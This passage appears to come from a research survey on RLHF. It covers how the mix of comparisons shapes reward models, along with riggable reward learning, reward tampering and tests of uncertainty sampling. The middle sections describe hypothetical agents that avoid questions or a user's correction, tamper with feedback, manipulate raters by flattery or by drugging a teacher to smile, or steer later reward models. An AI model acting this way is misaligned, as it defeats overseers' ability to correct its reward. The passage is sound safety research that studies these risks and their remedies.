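With equal weights, A wins an average of 65 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 60 per cent and C wins 25 per cent. The ranking A, B, C follows these averages, which are called Borda scores after the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to uniformly random pairs ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided that the model can give each response any score.

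The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit with equal weights, a response's average observed win rate equals its average predicted win rate. The predicted average rises with the response's own score. If each response also counts as drawing with itself, all responses have the same opponents, so the same increasing function links score to average win rate for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore gets a higher learned score.

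Halpern and colleagues' version allows any distribution of responses, not just a uniform one, as long as both members of each pair are drawn from it independently. The ranking then follows each response's average win rate against responses drawn from that distribution. Changing the distribution can change the ranking, and so can filling the candidate pool with near-duplicates of one response.

Shirali and colleagues give a case in which a very small change is enough. Two equally large groups of raters assign these rewards to three responses:

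| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data. Response 2 ranks first if response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses, but response 1 ranks first if that share is 4 per cent. Response 2 has the higher average reward, 5 against 4.5, so the extra comparisons with response 3 move the ranking away from the order of average rewards. Such a small change in the data can reverse the ranking because responses 1 and 2 almost tie head to head, at 49.8 per cent against 50.2, and reversing a near-tie changes the scores only slightly. But Halpern and colleagues caution that training a policy hard against a reward model can turn a small gap in scores into a large shift in behaviour.

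Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four answers, then calculated which answer would win under different mixes of comparisons. Moving a fifth of the probability in the mix was enough to change the Borda winner. They calculated the comparisons from real opinions rather than collecting them, and they selected this question as an illustration. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

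A rule that selects individual pairs departs further from Borda, because different responses then face different opponents. In the three-response example, if A–C is 0.6 times as common as each other pair, A wins 59 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 60 per cent. A still has the higher learned score, because a larger share of its comparisons were against its stronger opponent.

### Neither ranking is simply the error

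Sixty per cent of the raters put B first, so B beats both A and C by a majority. B is therefore a defensible answer and not just a product of biased sampling, even though A is the Borda winner.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that a language model should return the majority's choice. In their example, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven pairwise votes and blue wins six, so the Borda rule selects red even though most people rank blue first. Blue would win if green, which nobody ranks first, were not an option.

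Supporters of Borda argue that it favours broadly acceptable options. Only 10 per cent of raters put A last, while 40 per cent put B last. Critics reply that it can also favour bland compromises. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that strongly wants long summaries, another that strongly wants short ones, and a third that slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win under Borda, although short and long ones both have a higher average reward.

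Average reward is a third standard, and win rates alone don't show which response does best by it. A is better on average if the 40 per cent who put B last care intensely and everyone else is nearly indifferent, but B is better if it is the 60 per cent who put B first who care intensely. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their example is an admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to discourage this information, although it matters a great deal to a minority.

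On this view, the objection to uncertainty sampling is that, as a side effect of saving labels, it changes which of several defensible standards the ranking follows. This is a narrower objection than saying it corrupts the correct reward. A developer who evaluates uncertainty sampling only by its accuracy per label may never notice the change.

Raters can disagree without creating this conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, learned scores rank responses by average reward if the variation between raters is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each response. Random lapses of attention might come close to meeting this requirement, but the requirement is not met when half the raters love a response, half hate it, and all are lukewarm about the alternative.

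### How much a bad mix can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose. It assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and that users choose between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model in which a parameter β multiplies the utility gaps. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half the achievable average utility.

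Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

when there are many possible responses. If a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.3.

The guarantee for RLHF depends on how the queries are chosen:

- If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution, and the policy is free to choose any response, distortion is at most D², or about 5.5 when β is 4.6.
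- If the policy must also stay close to its starting point, as is usual for language models, the worst case grows exponentially with β.
- If the designer can choose any distribution over pairs, the distortion has no upper limit at all, even if every pair has some chance of appearing.

The exponential case arises because the comparisons and the policy concentrate on different responses. One response, c, appears in most queries, so the fitted reward model predicts comparisons with c more accurately and the rare comparison between a and b less accurately. But the starting policy almost never produces c, and the trained policy must stay close to it, so training mainly affects how often the policy produces a rather than b. The trained policy can then favour the one with far lower average utility.

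The proof for the unlimited case uses a long chain of responses, each of which narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. The users form three equal groups. At each step, the group that likes the current response most loses all its utility, while the other two groups each gain slightly less than half that amount. If β is 5, the second response wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with the first, although average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325. Almost all the queries compare neighbours in the chain, so the learned scores rise along it. The policy picks the last response, and a longer chain can bring that response's average utility arbitrarily close to zero.

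These populations are built to make RLHF fail, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not predict what happens under ordinary selection rules. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting policy. They point to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as one system with a selective mix of comparisons. It ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. They see this as a reason for concern but do not measure any loss on the leaderboard.

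Nash learning from human feedback, one of the methods they analyse, trains a policy to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against any rival policy. It achieves the best possible distortion, D, under every mix that gives each pair some chance of appearing. It uses each pair's win rate directly, so the number of queries about a pair affects only how precisely that rate is known. In the three-response example, it selects B under every mix that includes all the pairs.

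### How far richer models reduce the effect

The effect comes from fitting preferences with a model that cannot represent them all, so a more flexible model should reduce it. Nash learning, for example, does not need a single score for each response. But with real language models, nobody can measure the win rate for every possible pair, so a model has to predict most of them. The derivation of the weighted loss did not depend on how the model produces q, so it also applies to a model that predicts preferences between pairs. If such a model is trained with the same loss and cannot fit all the preferences, its errors also depend on the mix of comparisons.

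Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores. A version with four possible scores, 1 to 4, fits the three-response example exactly:

- A has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 3 and a 20 per cent chance of scoring 2.
- B has a 60 per cent chance of scoring 4 and a 40 per cent chance of scoring 1.
- C always scores 2.

Drawing the scores independently and splitting ties evenly reproduces the raters' win rates of 40, 90 and 60 per cent. Once the model can fit every pair, changing the mix of comparisons no longer forces its predictions away from those rates.

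The policy still needs a single number to maximise, and the distributions do not determine which one. A and B have the same average score, 2.8, but B has the higher median and A has the better worst case. If the scale had a fifth level and B's high score were 5 instead of 4, the predicted win rates would stay the same but B would have the higher average. The richer model removes the selection rule's influence on the predictions, but the designer must still choose explicitly between A and B.

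Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on real data in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. An ordinary reward model did so on 52 per cent of the prompts when trained on the helpfulness data, 4 per cent when trained on the harmlessness data, and 25 per cent when trained on both. The mix of data changed what the model learned, but this is not a clean test of selecting pairs, because the halves differed in what raters had to judge as well as in which responses they compared.

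The two versions that learned score distributions from the combined data ranked the harmful response higher on 31 and 32 per cent of the prompts, slightly more often than the ordinary model. Ranking responses by a very low point in their score distributions cut those rates to 20 and 13 per cent. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was about 66 per cent, compared with 68 for the ordinary model. The improvement came from this cautious ranking, which the designers had to choose.

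Another approach is to give each group of raters its own reward model. The three-response example would need only two groups, the 60 per cent who put B first and the 40 per cent who put A first. Within each group, a single set of scores can match the win rates as closely as desired, and a different mix of queries would change only how precisely those scores are estimated. The developer could then combine the groups, weighting each by its share of the population rather than its share of the answers.

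Shirali and colleagues show that the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, so learning it requires knowing which answers came from the same person or group. Pairing each answer with another from the same rater allows an approximate correction. If every group answers every query, a DPO-style method can learn the right policy in the limit, but only by discarding the queries on which the groups disagree. They prove that no such method can use those queries. Separate reward models avoid this waste but require more training and storage.

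Halpern and colleagues explain that one answer per rater is not enough, because an even split between two responses could mean that everybody is indifferent or that two equal groups hold strong and opposite views. They report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater can identify the full distribution of preferences. A rule for selecting comparisons would then have to choose raters as well as pairs, and ask the same raters more than once.

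If the members of a group still disagree in ways their scores cannot express, the mix matters again within that group. Developers can look for this by comparing predicted and observed win rates. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) provides a formal test of whether comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model. The number of answers the test needs per pair does not grow with the number of items. Its guarantees assume that the set of compared pairs does not depend on the raters' answers, so they do not cover active selection, which uses earlier answers to choose later pairs.

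## The view that a learner can steer its reward through what it asks

A policy that writes the responses raters compare helps determine the mix of comparisons its own reward depends on. Armstrong and colleagues see a danger in this, because an agent that is still learning its reward can get more reward either by doing its task better or by ending up with an easier task.

Their running example is a child who decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent. That parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. The banker's reward is worth 10 and easy to obtain, while the doctor's is worth 1 and hard. The child cannot change what either parent would say, but can choose which one to ask. Whether this counts as learning depends on the answers the child expects.

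### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues describe everything that happens to an agent as a history h of alternating actions and observations. A learning process ρ takes a complete history and assigns each possible reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ). The definition is loose enough to include an agent that writes down its own reward.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every history

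P(R | h, ρ) = sum over environments μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

The last factor is the agent's belief about which environment it is in, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Its actions can change how much it learns, but not which environment it is in.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent cannot shift the learned reward on average. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point h′ in the agent's life,

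sum over complete histories h of P(h | h′, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduced the paper, explains the condition with a coin that has landed out of sight. Heads will give the agent one reward function and tails another. If the agent looks, it is equally likely to become certain of heads or of tails, so its belief is still 50–50 on average, the same as if it had not looked. If the agent can also turn the coin over, it can make heads certain, so the process is riggable.

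Choosing informative questions passes this test. A learner that picks queries by expected information gain affects how fast its uncertainty shrinks. But if it updates by Bayes' rule and has the right model of the rater, then whichever query it picks, its belief after the answer equals its belief before when averaged over the possible answers.

### One child under three expectations

Suppose the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. Asking either parent then reveals a fact about the world that was settled in advance, so the process is uninfluenceable.

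Now suppose that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the choice of parent does not change the expected reward function, and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because no rule η can fit both parents' answers in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother makes the banker's reward certain while leaving that world possible, so η must assign that world the banker's reward. By the same reasoning, hearing "doctor" from the father requires η to assign it the doctor's reward.

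Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child now determines the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. A child who maximises reward asks the mother and gets a reward of 10.

Riggable processes can also make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields only 1. But asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions: 10 instead of 9 under the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, but that for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does.

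### A chess player that prefers to lose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps. This leaves the average reward function unchanged but reverses which reward function the agent gets for each result of the toss.

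The paper's central theorem is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The first part holds because the agent's beliefs about fixed facts cannot shift on average. The counterpart is defined on a large enough set of possible environments. It has the same predictions about observations as the original process and the same average reward function after every complete history, so the two processes have the same optimal behaviour.

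The counterpart may be strange. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, it assigns the world where both parents say "banker" 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. Where both say "doctor", it swaps the two rewards, and where the parents disagree, it assigns an equal mixture. Hearing "banker" from the mother leaves two possible worlds, and their rewards average to exactly the banker's reward. So the theorem shows that facts about the world could account for what the agent learns, but not that a designer would have wanted those facts to decide it. The chess player has such a counterpart too.

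### The gridworld experiments and the counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues also put the child into a grid of twelve squares. The father stands one square to the west of the start and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies to the north, worth 10 under the banker's reward, and a stethoscope lies to the south, worth 1 under the doctor's. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent uses the average of the two reward functions.

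They compared this ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by following a fixed default policy π₀. The corresponding rule is

P(R | η, μ) = sum over h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

π₀ and the environment determine the right-hand side, so the agent cannot change it, and any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way. In the experiment, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would say. Both agents learned by trial and error, over 1,000 runs of each setup.

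| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its reward as it counts it | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
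| The parents agree, on either career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because the money counts in full only after she has spoken. More troublingly, the agent in the second row avoids asking and collects half the value of the money, because any question would turn its reward into the doctor's. In the third row, it asks the father only because he is nearer.

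The paper explains the counterfactual idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence that function. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, writing a note does not change the reward function.

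This remedy has drawbacks. Someone must choose the default policy, and if the designers had chosen a walk to the west, the father's answers would have been the correct ones. The agent must also predict what would have happened under a policy it did not follow. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the agent can learn to do this only if the process that produces the reward works the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. They add that an uninfluenceable agent may still benefit from extracting information faster, for instance by forcefully interrogating its user.

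A deeper objection, from a reader's comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, is that an uninfluenceable process stops the agent from changing the reward function but not from manipulating the person whose behaviour the function measures. Suppose the reward function is fixed from the start and measures how much the human teacher smiles. No action can change the reward function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent could still earn more reward by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

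Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable process requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. But people use human feedback partly because it lets them correct a reward after the agent has found an exploit in it.

### From parents to comparisons

In RLHF, the learning process is the fitting of the reward model, and its inputs are the raters' answers. Suppose that a policy produces the responses A, B and C from the earlier three-response example with probabilities a, b and c, and that each query pairs two independent draws. As with Borda scores, the ranking then follows each response's average win rate against this mix. Counting each response as drawing with itself, the averages are

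- A: 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.9c
- B: 0.6a + 0.5b + 0.6c

The difference between them is 0.3c − 0.1(a + b), which equals 0.4c − 0.1 because the three probabilities sum to 1. A outranks B when C makes up more than a quarter of the responses and ranks below B when C makes up less. How the remaining responses are split between A and B doesn't affect their order. The fitted scores below are for the case where A and B are equally common.

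| Share of C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.23 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0 |

No rater ranks C first, and C comes last in every row. But the amount of C produced still determines whether A or B comes first, because A beats C by a wider margin than B does. This process is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, because the learned reward depends on the policy even though the win rates are fixed. If A were easier to produce than B, a learner could gain by adding C to the pool until A ranked first.

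*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies a related trick, showing how "strategic nomination" of models can raise a language model's rank on leaderboards that use Bradley–Terry scores. One remedy it tests weights the model at rank r by 1/r, so that weak models count for less.

The analogy with the child is incomplete. The child can compare 10 with 1 because both rewards use the same scale, but comparisons do not determine where zero lies. Whether a policy would gain by switching from one reward model to another therefore depends on how developers normalise the scores. If they set the average over the compared responses to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, the top response scores about 0.2 when C makes up 10 per cent of those responses and about 0.6 when it makes up 40 per cent. A learner that added more C responses to the pool and then stopped adding them would therefore get a higher score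 for its best response.

### The argument needs a bad fit or a missing comparison

A policy can change the mix of comparisons without affecting the learned reward. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the mix does not matter when the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences. With unlimited answers and full coverage, the learned reward then depends only on what raters prefer, which is a fact about the environment, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

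In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove a converse, that if the best-fitting scores get even one pair wrong, another mix of the same responses yields different scores. Their proof raises the share of one member of the misjudged pair and halves the share of every other response. The misjudged pair then counts for more, so the old scores no longer reproduce each response's average win rate, as the best fit must. A single set of scores seldom fits everyone's preferences about real language models' responses, so some mix will usually change the reward. The theorem does not show that the change is large, or that a policy could find a mix that benefits it.

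Missing comparisons give a learner a second way to steer its reward, even when the reward model could fit every preference. If the policy never produces some kind of response, raters never judge it, and its score depends on how the network generalises. The gridworld agent that asked no questions is a similar case.

*learning and manipulating learning* describes a similar case. An AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one of whom lies. Once it is 99 per cent sure which guard is truthful, it must accept that guard's answer as final. When it is 98 per cent sure, it expects the truthful guard to say "cake", but death is much easier to maximise. More evidence would lower its reward, so it stops looking. The post warns that combining Bayesian updating with function approximation can be exploitable too, and a neural reward model is a function approximator.

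### Why an ordinary policy-gradient step does not look ahead

The argument also needs a learner for which future reward models matter. The usual way of training a policy does not supply one. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and r_φ(y) the score of response y. A policy-gradient step changes θ in the direction

E[r_φ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)],

which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Here φ is a constant. If developers later refit the reward model to the policy's new responses, φ comes to depend on θ, and the full effect of θ on later scores includes a second term:

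E[∇_φ r_φ(y)] · dφ/dθ.

This term is the payoff from steering the reward model. An ordinary step neither computes nor estimates it.

When C's share is exactly a quarter and A and B are equally common, A and B each score 1.10, C scores 0, and the average is about 0.82. The step therefore makes C rarer. To pad the pool with C, the policy would have to produce more of a response that currently scores well below average, and nothing in the gradient rewards that.

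The policy still changes its reward. Once C's share falls below a quarter, the next reward model ranks B above A. The timing of the refit can also matter. Suppose C starts at 40 per cent, so that A ranks first. If developers refit often and the policy still produces some of each response, C becomes rarer and B overtakes A. If they train the policy until it produces only A, raters never see B again and A stays first. The policy strongly influences the outcome in both cases, although its training gives it no incentive to do so.

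*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learning algorithm would not discover it even with unlimited capacity and experience. During RLHF, the incentive to steer a later reward model can be present but hidden from the policy gradient.

Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicted two random numbers, and predicting one badly made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own later predictions easier did better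 and were copied, so the bad predictions spread even though the loss function was the same. The proposed fix was to rotate learners among copies of the environment so that none benefited from making later predictions easier. It worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

A similar thing could happen in RLHF if developers ran many training runs and kept the policies with the highest final scores, since some of those might have scored well by shifting their reward models. An agent whose training rewards it across several refits would also have a direct incentive to shift its reward model. A policy that can reason about how its present responses will affect its later training might have this incentive too, if its goals extend that far. Whether trained systems do any of this is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

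### Which way a far-sighted learner would steer

Which way an agent steers its reward depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct the mistake by visiting the user, and it can also step on tiles that change its reward function directly.

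An agent that maximises whatever reward it will observe steps on the tiles until both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collects both. Armstrong and colleagues worry about this kind of agent. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another agent judges the future by its current reward function but plans as though that function would never change. It has no reason to seek or avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds. An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward visits the user as soon as possible.

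If the rock-gatherer chose which responses were compared, it would withhold those whose ratings might change its reward model, whether or not the new reward was easier to obtain. The agent that plans as though its reward function will not change is the closest match to a policy-gradient step, which holds φ fixed. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, provided that the function scores only states of the world and does not itself affect them. They use causal diagrams, which can establish that an incentive is absent but not that one is present.

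### Asking about actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related problem, in which an agent's action corrupts the feedback on that same action. In the proposed solution, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, a, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the rating.

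Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it gets a rating of 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that it chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, each with even chances. It then tampers half the time, whichever action it asks about, so the average rating is 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. Working still rates 1 higher, which is the true difference, and the agent learns to work.

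The general proof follows the same reasoning. If tampering adds an amount c to the rating, the expected policy-gradient update contains the extra term

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

The two expectations separate because the action that caused c is independent of k. The second is always zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings.

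Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. A policy-gradient agent trained on approval of its own actions tampered in 18 per cent, and a decoupled one in 6 per cent, the same rate as an agent whose feedback was out of reach. Most of the reduction therefore came from training on immediate approval, which removes the benefit of setting up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A trained network, not people, supplied the approval, and the results are averages of two runs.

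In a second version of the method, based on Q-learning, the frequency of questions can matter. The policy generates more questions about some actions than others, so the algorithm updates those actions' estimated values more often. Without a correction for this imbalance, the algorithm can converge on tampering even with the same feedback. In the apple world, removing the correction raised the tampering rate from 12 to 19 per cent.

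The guarantee covers only corruption that affects every query equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Language models can easily do the equivalent with flattery. A rater has to read a flattering response to judge it, so the flattery affects that rating in particular, regardless of what the model sends to anyone else.

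The method also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. The supervisor must foresee the consequences of an action that nobody carries out, which is harder than judging one whose results are visible. The experiments used about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a policy that avoids tampering in training will also avoid it in new situations.

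Decoupling also does not solve the three-response problem. The queries still come from the policy's own distribution, so if a misspecified reward model were trained on the ratings, a policy that produced more of C would raise C's share of the comparisons and could make the model rank A above B. To prevent that, the designer would have to take the queries from a source the policy does not control.

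## Does estimated uncertainty find the reward model's errors?

The case for choosing queries by uncertainty assumes that the pairs a reward model is unsure about are also the pairs it gets wrong. It also assumes that the rater's answers correct those errors and that the corrections carry over to unlabeled pairs. Experiments can test all three assumptions together by giving an uncertainty rule and random selection the same candidate pool, raters and number of labels. Since 2017, rules based on uncertainty alone have mostly beaten random selection in simulated robotics, where a program supplies the ratings, but have mostly failed to beat it on text.

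### Early tests on robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reran their experiments with queries chosen at random instead of by ensemble disagreement, keeping the three reward models. A program with access to the true score answered as many queries as the contractors had, with five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game. Based on the learning curves, they remarked that disagreement did worse than random choice in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wrote that disagreement did better in about three quarters of the tasks in the same experiments. The two descriptions are compatible, and with so few runs, some of the differences in either direction may be chance.

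Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went back to choosing comparisons at random. They wrote that the 2017 ensemble method had not improved on random selection and had slowed down updates to the reward model. They gave no figures, but three of them had helped design the ensemble method.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) was more favourable to uncertainty. It tested several selection rules on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs for each. Ensemble disagreement and uncertainty sampling with a single model both beat random selection. A rule that spread its queries evenly over the candidate pool, regardless of the model's predictions, did not beat random selection and took longer to run. When the simulated rater could declare ties, the uncertainty rules drew more ties than the other rules but still produced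 better policies. Ties are informative because they show that two scores should be equal.

Uncertainty sampling had an advantage in this benchmark that it lacks with human raters. Four of the six simulated raters always gave the same answer to the same query. With such a rater, a prediction near 50 per cent means that the reward model hasn't learned which clip the rater prefers or that the clips are almost equally good. With human raters, it can also mean that the raters disagree.

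### Gains from a fixed stock of recordings

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied policies that learn entirely from recorded behaviour. A selection rule picks pairs of clips from the recordings, and a rater compares them. The reward model, trained on these comparisons, scores every recorded moment. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on those scores without letting the policy act.

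Shin and colleagues first found that many standard tasks were unsuitable for testing reward models. On several, the policy did about as well with a constant reward as with the true reward, because imitating the recordings was enough. Any two selection rules would look equally good on such a task. They therefore concentrated on five tasks in which an uninformative reward clearly made the policy worse.

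The disagreement rule counted how seven reward models voted on each pair. Seven models allow four levels of disagreement, so the rule can sort candidates into four groups. With three models it could sort them into only two, because three models either all agree or split two to one.

The table compares this rule with random selection when a program supplied the answers. A policy score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than one that acts at random. The accuracy columns show how often the reward model picked the better clip in new pairs after ten rounds of queries.

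| Task | Policy score, random | Policy score, disagreement | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 87% | 92% |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 69% | 78% |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 87% | 94% |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 84% | 88% |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 98% | 99% |

Disagreement made the reward model more accurate in every task and the policy better in four. The exception was the traffic task, where the policy was worse despite the more accurate reward model. Similarly, in the medium maze, a rule based on information gain produced the most accurate reward model of all, at 82 per cent, but the policy scored 71.0, no better than with random selection.

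The policy scores are also less reliable than they look, because each is an average of three runs. When Shin and colleagues recalculated them with a formula that gives the middle run two-thirds of the weight, the lead in the medium maze shrank from about 15 points to less than one. When they trained the policies with a different algorithm, random selection scored higher in both mazes (87.0 to 54.8 and 41.1 to 33.1).

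The benefit also depended on when selection began. On the running robot, choosing comparisons by disagreement helped most when the reward models had already trained on 50 random comparisons. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few for the models' disagreement to be informative, and that 100 were enough to learn the task without further selection.

Six people then replaced the program, each answering 100 random queries about the medium maze. Each rule picked 15 of those answers to train on. When the rules picked from one person's answers, random selection averaged 119.75 on the task's own scale and disagreement averaged 117.25, while the true reward gave 134.6. When the rules could pick from all 600 answers, disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection 122.5. Information gain scored only 103.6.

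Shin and colleagues attribute the loss of the advantage to the size of the pool, since a rule that picks 15 queries from 100 has much less to choose from than one that searches a whole dataset. That may be right, but the experiment both shrank the pool and replaced a perfectly consistent rater with people.

### Summaries judged by people

Gleave and Irving tested selection rules on language models, using 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People had already judged every pair, so the rules only determined which judgments were revealed. A program repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the judgment for the pair the rule ranked highest, until it had revealed 4,096. The rules were uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and a form of Thompson sampling. Over five runs, none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

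A small gain could have escaped notice, because the best that the same model could do was not far above chance. Even after training on all the comparisons, it agreed with raters only about 62 per cent of the time, give or take three points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A second experiment tested the uncertainty estimates directly. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew artificial answers from those predictions and trained ensembles on some of them. Because they knew the true probability for every pair, they could compare each ensemble's error with the disagreement among its members.

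The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and the reward model's error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and 0.36 for ensembles of 42. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. At best, disagreement explained about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is weak but not useless. As a rough guide, if the two follow a joint normal distribution, the most disputed of 16 random pairs would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, while the largest error among the 16 would be about 1.8 above. Selecting pairs by disagreement should therefore have found somewhat larger errors than random selection did, so the lack of any gain needs a further explanation.

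Gleave and Irving offer two conjectures. One is that variability in raters' judgments outweighs the uncertainty due to what the reward model hasn't learned, so uncertainty sampling uses its labels on pairs where people simply disagree. Such pairs are common in preference data, since two people judging the same pair of texts typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time.

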